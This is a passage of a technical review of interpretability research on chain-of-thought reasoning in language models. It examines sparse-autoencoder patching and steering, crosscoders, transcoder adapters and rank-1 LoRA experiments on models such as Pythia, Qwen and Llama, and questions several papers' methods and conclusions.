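Longer units also make it harder to tell whether a feature belongs to a circuit. A chunk average does not record which token held the 36, so researchers cannot use it to copy that result from one position to another and see whether the final answer changes. Token-level features allow this kind of patching, which researchers have tried on GSM8K.

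## What happens when candidate features are patched, suppressed or amplified

### Moving features between prompts

If worked examples in a prompt activate features that help a model solve a problem, copying those features into a run without the examples should make the right answer more likely. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tested this on Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, two open models trained on general text. Neither was fine-tuned on maths, so the experiment concerns the effect of a prompt, not of maths training.

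Each problem came from the GSM8K training set and went into two prompts. The CoT prompt began with three worked examples, always the same three, with step-by-step solutions. The plain prompt contained only the problem. The experiment then had five steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream at layer 2, at the last token.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to turn each activation into a list of feature strengths.
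3. Choose K features and overwrite their strengths in the plain prompt's list with those from the CoT prompt's list.
4. Decode the mixed list into an activation and let the rest of the model run from there.
5. Compare the log-probability of the right answer before and after the patch.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt. They used two sizes, with four or eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. They patched the K features whose strengths differed most between the prompts, then repeated the experiment with K random features.

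| Model | Dictionary | Change in log-probability with the top-ranked features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 4× | over +2.5 with two features, then down to about +1.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8× | over +3.2 with two features, then about +2.4 |
| Pythia-70M | 4× | no gain, falling to about −8 |
| Pythia-70M | 8× | below zero throughout, about −3 at worst |

If the log-probabilities use natural logarithms, an increase of 3.2 makes the right answer about 25 times as likely. In the smaller model, the log-probability for individual problems moved by as much as 30 in either direction, which looks more like disruption than help.

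In the larger model, random features often did better than the top-ranked ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, most of which the ranking misses. They also conclude that CoT prompts make the larger model's reasoning more faithful, meaning that its written steps better reflect how it reaches its answers.

### What the patch may have carried

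This measurement provides little evidence about written steps, because it is taken before the model has written any. For the pencil problem, the score would rise if 28 became more likely straight after the question. A model about to reason in writing would start with something like "The teacher has", and there is no written 36 yet for the features to carry forward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they patched only the last token and did not trace effects through the reasoning.

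The two prompts also differ in much more than reasoning. The three worked examples show that the text consists of maths problems, that an answer follows each question and that the answer is a number of modest size. Any of these cues could make 28 more likely, along with 27 and 29. Chen and colleagues measured only the right answer, so we can't tell whether the likelihood of wrong numbers rose just as much.

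Layer 2 probably holds information about the kind of text rather than a solution. Nikankin and colleagues could not recover the answer to even a single sum until about layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, like Pythia-2.8B. Chen and colleagues explain in the AAAI conference version of their paper that they chose layer 2 because earlier work had found features in early layers easier to interpret. The two prompts may also end in different tokens, since the CoT prompt ends with "A:" and the paper describes the plain prompt as the problem alone.

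The success of random features may also have a simpler explanation, which is that many of the patches only replaced zeros with zeros. The paper describes the random features in one place as sampled from the full dictionary and in another as sampled from features active under the CoT prompt. If they came from the full dictionary, which has 10,240 features in the smaller version for Pythia-2.8B, and, say, 100 of these were active in either run, a random set of 20 would contain an active feature only about one time in five. Otherwise, all 20 features would be zero in both runs.

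Such a patch adds nothing from the CoT prompt, but it can still change the output by replacing the original activation with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. If the unpatched run used the original activation, some of the measured gain could come from this replacement. The paper does not report whether the unpatched run also went through the autoencoder.

The same feature number refers to unrelated features in the separate dictionaries. If each prompt's activation went through its own encoder, the patch copied strengths between unrelated features, and ranking them by difference was meaningless. Random features might then do just as well as the top-ranked ones. Using one encoder for both prompts would avoid this, but it is unclear from the paper which encoder processed which activation.

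Pythia-2.8B also solves almost none of these problems. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, a page of leaderboard results, lists its accuracy on GSM8K as 1.06% with five worked examples in the prompt, or 14 of the 1,319 test problems. Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy, and a right answer that becomes 25 times as likely may still be very unlikely. The model may perform parts of the computation, but it rarely produces successful chain-of-thought reasoning that a patch could transfer.

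The comparison between model sizes is also uncertain. Layer 2 is a third of the way through Pythia-70M but only a sixteenth of the way through Pythia-2.8B. The preprint says the results reveal a scale threshold, but the published abstract describes only a contrast between the two sizes.

The most useful control for finding out what the features encode would be to patch in features from the CoT prompt for a different problem. If features from a problem about train tickets raise the probability of 28 as much as the pencil problem's own features do, they encode the format or the type of task. If only the pencil problem's own features help, they encode something about that problem. The plain prompt should also include the same three examples as the CoT prompt, with their answers but without the steps, and the experiment should use one dictionary for both prompts.

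Even then, a patch at the end of the question could not test whether the model uses its written steps. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) address this more directly in *Bypassing the Rationale*. They patch activations layer by layer and compare the resulting losses in performance to isolate the influence of the written reasoning from computation that bypasses it.

### Suppressing the most active features

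Cheng and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that can solve much harder problems. It writes its reasoning in a thinking block and then gives a final solution. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 13 and added up each feature's activation over many tokens. They took the three features with the highest totals on an easy set of competition problems and suppressed each one while the model wrote its thinking block.

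| Effect of suppressing the feature | 28634 | 4416 | 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas in LaTeX (maths typesetting code), per 1,000 tokens | −40 | −35 | −30 |
| Boxed answers retained | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Phrases such as "wait" and "let me", per 1,000 tokens | +34 | −19 | −4 |
| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Different words as a share of all words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share representations rather than relying on separate modules. If so, the same feature could help both to work out a step and to lay it out, and asking which of the two it belongs to would often be the wrong question.

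The most active features may track format or style rather than reasoning, which would also fit the results. Choosing features by total activity favours those that fire throughout the text. Feature 4416 was almost equally active on easy, medium and hard problems, with average strengths of 75.2, 72.8 and 73.9. A feature that tracks the style of the thinking block would behave this way, though a general reasoning feature might too. When the model skipped its thinking block, the most active feature was 10770, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a formatter that responds to LaTeX.

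Their examples for feature 4416 include a calculation, "8.97 squared is about 80.4609", as well as phrases such as "Wait, let's see". If sparsity favours stable cues, as Ma and colleagues argue, the feature could reliably activate during such calculations but mostly represent their wording.

General damage could explain much of the table without either account. A model stuck in its thinking block never writes a boxed answer. Longer output also lowers the other measures. If the model wrote all its usual formulas and no more, but its output was 5.5 times the normal length, the number of formulas per 1,000 tokens would fall by 82%. Longer texts also repeat more words. The number of different words grows roughly with the square root of a text's length, so length alone would reduce their share by about 58% for feature 28634, close to the measured 63%.

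Suppressing feature 28634 made hesitation phrases more common, while suppressing feature 4416 made them rarer. General damage alone does not explain this difference, so the two features probably affect the style of the text in different ways.

Cheng and colleagues report neither accuracy nor a control with random features. Without an accuracy score that accepts the right number anywhere in the output, we don't know whether the model still worked it out in its longer outputs. A fair control is hard to design because no other features are as active as the top three. One option would be to subtract random directions of the same total size. If that also produced long outputs without boxed answers, we could conclude little about these particular features from the results.

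### A steered feature or a single word

Amplifying a feature can raise accuracy on GSM8K, but so can the much simpler intervention of giving the model a single guiding word. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tried both steering and a guiding word on two base models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

Xie looked for features that were among the most active at the end of a prompt with worked examples but not at the end of a prompt without them. He then steered with one such feature, using a strength that started high and fell over the first eight or nine tokens. Keeping the strength constant made the smaller model write "Since Since Since". He also steered with the average difference between activations under the two prompts, a method that needs no autoencoder.

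| Help given to the model | Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K (%) | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| One steered feature | 18.9 | 52.2 |
| A single word instead | 18.4 ("Since") | 51.6 ("to") |
| Average difference between prompts | 13.0 | 58.7 |
| A single word instead | 16.4 ("If") | 58.2 ("First") |
| Eight worked examples | 27.3 | 69.7 |

In these figures, an answer is correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output. For Gemma-2-2B, steering the feature led to six more correct answers than "Since" did, out of 1,319 problems. The gap is the same under a stricter rule that accepts only the last number.

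The word "First" alone closed about three-quarters of the gap between no help and eight worked examples for Gemma-2-9B. That word contains nothing about the problem and can't supply the multiplication or subtraction, so the model must already have been able to do much of the arithmetic. The steered features performed almost exactly like words, so they most likely worked the same way, by starting the answer in a way that led to written steps. Xie acknowledges that neither kind of steering consistently beat simple prompts.

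### Switching on written reasoning

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues report larger gains in models told to answer directly. They looked for features whose activation at the first generated token differed most between a CoT prompt and a direct one, tested them one at a time on training problems, and kept those that helped. During evaluation, they amplified between one and ten features, depending on the model, and only while it was generating the first token.

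The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct | Direct, steered | CoT | CoT, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) | 84.1% (227) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) | 96.5% (257) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) | 59.6% (393) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) | 62.5% (422) |
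| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) | 82.8% (232) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) | 92.8% (168) |

These gains depend on which features are steered. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with random active features from the same layer gave an average accuracy of 26.1% over ten runs, close to the 24.5% without steering. However, the paper's claim that the larger models match or exceed ordinary CoT prompting when steered does not hold on GSM8K. Steering was less accurate than CoT prompting by about seven percentage points in the 70-billion-parameter model and about 22 points in Gemma-3-12B.

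The steered models also wrote out their reasoning. Their outputs were much longer than direct answers, and the examples contain written steps. In one illustration, steering changed Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token from an answer-like token, such as a number or dollar sign, to "Let". The model then continued without further steering, using its own earlier text as usual.

Several other results suggest that steering switches the model into written reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering the single feature lost most of its effect if applied even slightly after the first token. Under a CoT prompt, the feature's activation was almost uncorrelated with whether the answer was correct (−0.02). A feature selected using science questions also improved accuracy on GSM8K, which would be surprising if it did arithmetic. When the prompt already asked for steps, steering changed accuracy by less than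 1.5 points in four of the six models.

With steering under a CoT prompt, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B gained nearly five points, more than sampling error would usually produce. Steering may have helped them reason, or made them write out steps they would otherwise skip. This comparison is more useful than steering a direct answer for distinguishing a feature that triggers step-by-step reasoning from the computation that follows, because the model is already writing steps.

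The researchers also tested whether the feature merely detects the language of step-by-step solutions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to restate each problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without calculating anything. The feature was less active than under the direct prompt, while several differently worded requests for reasoning activated it strongly. This is good evidence that the feature does not simply respond to those three words. It could still be a feature that makes the model begin with "Let". Supplying "Let" as the first word without steering would test this, and Xie's results suggest that doing so might recover much of the gain.

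It's also unclear whether the model normally relies on this feature to start reasoning. Across 200 problems, its highest activation in the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 under the CoT prompt and 0.01 under the direct prompt. The standard deviation under the CoT prompt was 0.41, so the feature was probably inactive in most replies and strong in a few. The correlation between prompt type and activation was 0.14, so prompt type accounts for only 2% of the variance in activation. Amplifying the feature can start written reasoning, but many CoT replies may start without it.

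Suppression provides the strongest evidence that these features do more than start the writing. The researchers suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B while it read a CoT prompt and wrote its reply. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on a set of logic puzzles. The GSM8K replies became slightly longer, from 421 to 479 tokens on average, so the model had not simply gone back to answering directly.

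The suppression test did not include random features as a control, although the steering test did. Removing 25 directions at every token is a far larger intervention than amplifying a few at the first token, and could have damaged the model generally. The researchers tuned the suppression strength separately for each dataset, so a control would need the same tuning.

A limit on reply length may have added to the apparent loss. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen3-4B's CoT replies averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests most reached a limit of about 512. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, replies under suppression, which were longer, would have been cut off more often before giving an answer. The limit may also have lowered the 61.1% baseline, which is far below the 93.2% that Verma measured for the larger Qwen3-8B. Counting unfinished replies separately,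 and checking the finished ones for wrong operations or wrong arithmetic, would show how much of the loss came from failed reasoning.

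## Comparing features before and after reasoning training

The patching and steering experiments above each used features from a single model, so they could not show what training had changed. Separate dictionaries for the models before and after reasoning training would not match, so Du and colleagues used a single dictionary throughout. Another solution is to train one dictionary on both models at once.

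### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads two models together. The experimenter runs the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model and records both activations at the same layer and token. The crosscoder turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths, z, then rebuilds each activation with its own set of directions:

```
z      = ReLU(E_base·h_base + E_ft·h_ft + b)
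ĥ_base = D_base·z + c_base
ĥ_ft   = D_ft·z + c_ft
```

Each feature therefore has one strength but two directions. The length of a direction indicates how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. Jack Lindsey and others, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, used these lengths to sort the features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give the score as:

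```
score = ½ · [1 + (‖d_ft‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_ft‖, ‖d_base‖)]
```

A feature counts as base-only if it scores below 0.1, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and fine-tuned-only if it scores above 0.9. A high score suggests only that training changed the feature, which could still detect answer boxes rather than contribute to reasoning.

### How shared features come to look new

The original crosscoder has a sparsity penalty that multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions:

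```
penalty for feature j = λ · z_j · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)
```

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a feature the base model already had look new. The first, which they call complete shrinkage, affects features that contribute less to the base model than to the fine-tuned one. Suppose a feature for the equals sign contributes a vector of length 2 to the fine-tuned model and one of length 0.5 to the base model. Its score should be 0.875, which is outside the fine-tuned-only range. If the feature's strength is 1 and λ is 1, the penalty takes 0.5 off each length, leaving 1.5 and 0. The score becomes 1, so the feature looks as if training created it, although training only quadrupled its contribution.

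In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into two features. Suppose both models represent "multiply these numbers" with the same direction. The crosscoder could learn one shared feature, or one feature with only a base direction and another with only a fine-tuned direction. The penalty is the same either way. Splitting helps when the concept is active on slightly different tokens in the two models, but it puts half of the concept in the fine-tuned-only group. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and fine-tuned-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

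They test for both problems with latent scaling. They take the direction of a feature that seems new in the fine-tuned model and find the multiple of it, β, that best fits the base model's activations. They then do the same for the fine-tuned model's activations and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They detect shrinkage by applying the test to the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and decoupling by applying it to the rebuilt part.

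In a comparison of Gemma-2-2B with its chat version, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as fine-tuned-only, but most of them failed this test. When Minder and colleagues used a BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the features it labelled fine-tuned-only passed. This crosscoder has no penalty on length, so short directions no longer shrink to nothing. It also limits the number of active features across a whole batch, so splitting a concept in two counts as two features towards the limit instead of one.

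The features from the BatchTopK crosscoder also explained more of the models' behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest scores, added either the higher-scoring or the lower-scoring half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of a reply, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 6% for the lower-scoring half. With the original crosscoder, the score did not identify the more useful half. Over full replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of this gap as the part they did rebuild.

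About 40% of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder found only in the chat model fired mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone changed the predictions at least as much as adding the higher-scoring half of the chat-only features. Much of what is new in the chat model therefore takes effect at template tokens.

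Dictionary size can also create apparent differences between the models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a toy setup in which the experimenter knows which factors the two models share. A gap in density between shared and exclusive features appeared when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 factors, but disappeared when it had 4,096 for 450.

### When the change is small

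BatchTopK can also make the opposite mistake and miss real changes. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model gives a total reduction of 1.2, so it takes priority over a new feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that this preference for shared features hides the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which are often small and rare.

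Their version reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features. The other 80% have a smaller limit on how many can be active at once, and they alone have to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

```
delta loss = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − (D_ft − D_base)·z_nonshared‖²
```

Kassem and colleagues also have each model reply to the same kinds of prompt, then run every reply through both models, which exaggerates the differences caused by training. They tested the method on ten models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had given these models false beliefs, a secret word or harmful habits, for example. Steering with the features the method found could strengthen or suppress the trained behaviour.

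None of the ten models had been trained to reason about maths. This approach could introduce a bias in models that have, because their replies differ from their base models' in layout and stock phrases as well as in reasoning. Training with a loss that prioritises differences might therefore pick out format features before reasoning features.

### Crosscoders on distilled models

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025), Baek and Tegmark used crosscoders to compare three distilled Qwen models (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) with their base models. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and was trained on activations from the middle layer. The training text was half DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces and half general text.

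Most features were shared by the models before and after distillation, and the number of features fell steeply as they became more specific to either. Among the features most specific to the distilled models, Baek and Tegmark found some that fired on expressions of doubt about the model's own reasoning, often near "wait", and others that fired on checks of a calculation. The 14-billion-parameter model had more distinctive features on average than the two smaller models.

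Baek and Tegmark then looked for features that often fired on cue words such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "But", and kept those with a longer direction in the distilled model than in the base model. Ablating these features lowered the distilled model's scores for the cue words but hardly changed the base model's. They conclude that the features cause certain types of reasoning in the distilled model.

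The experiment supports the narrower claim that the features help the model produce the cue words. It did not measure whether the model still reached the right answers after ablation. The difference between the models is also partly due to how the features were selected. Baek and Tegmark chose features that contribute more to the distilled model, so ablating one removes less from the base model.

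Their steering examples also suggest that the features affect the style of the reasoning more than its result. Strengthening one feature made the model check its answer to "What is 5-1?" repeatedly. Strengthening another made it answer a question about the sequence 16, 32, 48 with less hesitation, but it gave the same answer, 64, as it had before steering.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same maths problems, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 26.0% to 68.4% with imitation and to 77.0% with reinforcement learning.

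Imitation produced many features nearly exclusive to the trained model, and reinforcement learning produced few. In imitation training, the most distinctive features appeared early and mostly stayed, while in reinforcement learning they kept changing. Park and colleagues found a similar contrast in attention heads. Shi and colleagues used the length penalty that causes shrinkage and decoupling, so some features that look exclusive are probably shared. These artefacts may exaggerate the contrast, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, since both comparisons used the same penalty.

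Shi and colleagues also looked for features that explain why reinforcement learning on maths improved scores on science and common-sense questions. They found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. They tested these features only on questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong. Ablating the features made the trained model miss 14–46% of these questions, and amplifying them made the base model answer 13–56% correctly.

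Selecting the questions this way makes both results hard to interpret. The trained model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance that changes their scores must lower the first and raise the second. Before training, the smaller model got 23.6% on a test with four options and 20.1% on one with five, both close to chance. If amplification had only made it guess again, about a quarter or a fifth of its wrong answers would have become right. Some of the gains are larger, but testing random features on the same questions would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen features. None of these interventions used maths problems.

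### What happens before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for features that influence whether a distilled Llama-8B model writes "wait". They stopped 620 solutions just before the first "wait" and estimated each feature's effect on the word's probability:

```
effect of feature j ≈ z_j · (d_j · gradient of the probability of "wait")
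```

Troitskii and colleagues kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. The first group mostly fired on words such as "wait" and "but". The second group was more varied, with some features firing when the model restarted its reasoning or reached a conclusion. It also contained more fine-tuned-only features, although they warn that classifying features this way is unreliable because of the artefacts that Minder and colleagues found.

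Steering with the features changed how the model continued a problem about three prime numbers that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model started over, brought up something irrelevant, expressed uncertainty or moved to a conclusion. Strengthening features from the first group often produced only strings of "wait". This was a single problem, so Troitskii and colleagues also tested four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, steering for the first 100 tokens.

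| Feature strengthened | Effect on "wait" it was selected for | Accuracy | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81% | – |
| 188 | lowers | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | lowers | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | lowers | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | raises | 61% | +45% |

With 100 problems, changes of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Feature 31748 clearly did harm, but the vector that Troitskii and colleagues added was one and a half times as long as the activation, so the damage may not be specific to that feature. All four features made the solutions longer, and none clearly improved accuracy.

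The distilled model may not have needed a new feature for this behaviour. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues also studied how a distilled Llama-8B model backtracks, abandoning one line of thought for another. They ran the distilled model's solutions through the base model and recorded the base model's activations at layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted the average activation across all the solutions to get a steering vector rather than a dictionary feature.

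Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, although the vector came entirely from the base model's activations. Adding it to the base model did not have this effect. Applying the same method to the distilled model's activations gave a similar vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). The base model's vector did not directly raise the scores of words such as "wait", so later layers of the distilled model must have used it to make those words more likely.

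Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed a representation the base model already had. They found only part of the mechanism, since the direction was active through much of the text and did not reliably predict backtracking. They measured backtracking by counting two words, although they checked those counts against human and model judgements.

This result shows that crosscoders can miss changes in how a model uses a feature. If both models contain the same direction but only the fine-tuned model uses it, a crosscoder will correctly label the feature as shared, so a search among the fine-tuned-only features won't find it. Finding such changes requires comparing what the models compute from their activations, as well as the activations themselves.

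### Transcoder adapters

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, developed a method that does this for MLP layers. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates an MLP layer by computing its output from its input through a list of features. Hu and colleagues trained theirs to imitate only the difference between two MLP layers:

```
MLP_fine-tuned(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + T(x)
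T(x) = D·ReLU(E·x + b) + c
```

The base layer stays frozen, and the adapter T supplies what training added. Every feature in T therefore describes a change in computation, even if it responds to something that the base model already represented. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, contrasts this approach with methods that compare activations. It also notes that the features in any dictionary method for comparing models may not represent the original faithfully.

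Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the distilled model that Cheng and colleagues studied. They gave each of the 28 layers an adapter with 8,192 features, about 229,000 in total. They trained the adapters on 50,000 reasoning traces by another model, QwQ-32B, using four kinds of loss:

- **Output loss** penalises next-token probabilities that differ from the distilled model's.
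- **Hidden-state loss** penalises differences in the residual stream after each layer.
- **Bridging loss** runs the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, in both directions, and penalises differences in the final predictions.
- **Sparsity loss** is the usual penalty on feature strengths.

The bridging loss discourages adapters that produce the right output through unrelated computations. Without it, the hidden states still matched closely, but mixing layers from the two models damaged the predictions more.

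The attention heads, embeddings and other parts outside the MLP layers came from the distilled model. If those parts alone could produce long reasoning, it would be wrong to attribute it to the adapters. Hu and colleagues therefore built a hybrid model with those parts, the base model's MLP layers and no adapters. They compared each model's most likely next token with the distilled model's.

| Model | Disagreement with the distilled model |
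|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
| Hybrid with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLP layers fully retrained | 8.5% |

The sparsest adapters averaged only 0.1 active features per layer per token, and the densest about 10. With adapters, the model wrote solutions as long as the distilled model's, averaging about 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 and 13,000 on AIME 2025. The adapters typically recovered between 50% and 90% of the accuracy that distillation had added. Fully retraining the MLP layers left a similar shortfall, which may therefore come from the difference in training data.

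The hybrid wrote replies of about 1,200 tokens and scored 56.0% on MATH-500 and 5.0% on AIME 2025. Hu and colleagues conclude that the changes to attention and embeddings are not enough to produce the reasoning behaviour. That is fair, but those changes could still be important. The hybrid combines parts that never trained together, and 32% of its replies broke down into repetitive text, compared with 0.2% of the distilled model's. The adapters also had the benefit of the distilled model's attention heads throughout. Combining the base model's attention heads with the distilled model's MLP layers would help show how much those heads contribute.

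### What the adapter features respond to

Hu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to classify 7,000 of the features, 250 from each layer. For each feature, they gave the model up to ten passages where the feature fired most strongly and the tokens that the feature promoted.

| Class | Share of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General language | about 48% | punctuation, common words, "therefore" |
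| Technical content | about 37% | equations, numbers, code, scientific terms |
| Reasoning-specific | 8.6% | "wait", self-correction, phrases for checking work |

The judge could not interpret most of the rest. Hu and colleagues find it notable that so few features relate to reasoning. They suggest that reasoning training may work more by increasing knowledge of maths, science and code than by adding mechanisms for reasoning.

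The classification does not support that conclusion, partly because its instructions limited the reasoning class to the style of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or thinking aloud. Numbers and equations went under technical content, so a feature that helped to turn 3*12 into 36 would count as technical. In a search for chain-of-thought circuits, the 37% classed as technical may be more promising than the 8.6% classed as reasoning, many of which could be format features for stock phrases.

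The percentages also count features without weighing their effects, so a class's share of the features could differ greatly from its share of the gain in accuracy. The labels are based only on text that activates the features, and they fit the strongest examples better than typical ones. When Hu and colleagues had another model use written descriptions to pick out text that activated a feature, the model was right 82–84% of the time for the strongest examples but only 69–73% for random ones, where guessing would score 50%.

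### Following one "Wait" through the model

Hu and colleagues used an attribution graph to find out what makes the model hesitate. The graph estimates how strongly tokens and features influence one another and the next token. The only features in the graph are adapter features. Influence can pass through the base model's MLP layers, but those layers are not nodes in the graph.

They traced a solution to the first problem of the 2025 AIME I, which asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 for which 17 divides 97 when both are written in base b. After about 1,100 tokens, the model had correctly concluded that the bases were 21 and 49 and that their sum was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

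The largest contributions came from what Hu and colleagues call hesitation output features, which directly promote "Wait" and similar words. Very few other adapter features influenced them, mainly template features, which fire only on the prompt's formatting, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The remaining influence came directly from the tokens of the text. Earlier uses of words like "wait" also made another one more likely, which fits language models' ordinary tendency to repeat patterns.

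The graph showed no meaningful link from the token "70", and no adapter feature for checking the answer or being uncertain about it. Graphs for other uses of "Wait" looked similar, including some from the middle of a solution. In these cases, the model seems to write "Wait" because it is producing the kind of text in which reasoning models use the word, not because it has detected a problem with the answer.

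The graph can't fully rule out a check. If the base model's layers already do the checking, the check would have no node of its own, although a check that used the proposed answer should still leave a link from "70". Even if doubt about the answer doesn't cause the word, writing the word may still prompt a useful check, as Ma and colleagues suggested for steered "wait" features.

### Removing the hesitation features

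Hu and colleagues next selected every feature that fitted either description. They found 4,812 hesitation output features, which had "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promoted most. Another 811 were template features, which fired most strongly at a fixed position in the prompt's formatting in at least 80% of their top examples. The 5,623 selected features make up 2.4% of the adapters' features.

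| Change to the model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapters | 5.5 |
| Hesitation output features removed | 1.5 |
| Both groups removed | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with template features only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation output features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

Removing both groups cut the average reply from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Removing or adding as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects. It isn't surprising that features chosen for promoting "wait" are necessary for it. The more informative result is that the two groups had a much larger effect together than separately, which supports the link in the attribution graph.

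When Hu and colleagues removed the features, accuracy did not fall on MATH-500, AMC 2023 or GPQA Diamond. On AIME 2025 it fell from 26% to 20%, about 18 fewer correct answers in 300 attempts at 30 problems. Hesitation may lead to useful checking on the hardest problems, but 30 problems are too few to be sure. Suppressing the same features in the distilled model itself also shortened its replies, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

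This is strong evidence that the features most recognisable as "reasoning" are not the main source of accuracy in this model, because the adapters were just as accurate without them on three of the four benchmarks. It gives little information about where the accuracy does come from. Most of the gain that the adapters recovered comes from the other 97.6% of the features, together with whatever the distilled attention heads contribute, and Hu and colleagues did not divide that gain among the classes.

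A natural next step would be to ablate the technical features and mark the answers leniently. If accuracy collapsed, swapping individual features between problems could show whether they carry intermediate results. GSM8K might be a good first test because its steps are short enough to check by hand, but Hu and colleagues did not use it. They also studied only one pair of models, and the distilled one had learned by imitation, so a model trained with GRPO may have changed in other ways.

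### How small a change can carry the gain

Another way to make a change easier to study is to keep it small from the start. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each. In a rank-1 adapter, the addition consists of just two vectors, u and v:

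```
new output = W·x + (v·x)·u
```

Ward and colleagues put an adapter on seven matrices in each of the 64 layers. Each adapter computes one number, v·x, and adds a fixed direction u scaled by that number, so 448 numbers per token describe everything the training added. The team trained the adapters on the s1K-1.1 solutions that Ma and colleagues also used, and compared the result with fine-tuning every parameter.

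| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. They seem unlikely to contain a new system for doing mathematics, so most of the computation was probably already in the model. The adapters might help the model use it by making solutions longer, or they might adjust the calculations inside each step. Benchmark scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

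Removing all the attention adapters lowered accuracy, but the model still did better than the base model. Removing all the MLP adapters lowered accuracy much more, and on one of the three benchmarks the score fell below the base model's. This result, from a larger model and a different method, agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that changes to MLP layers are essential.

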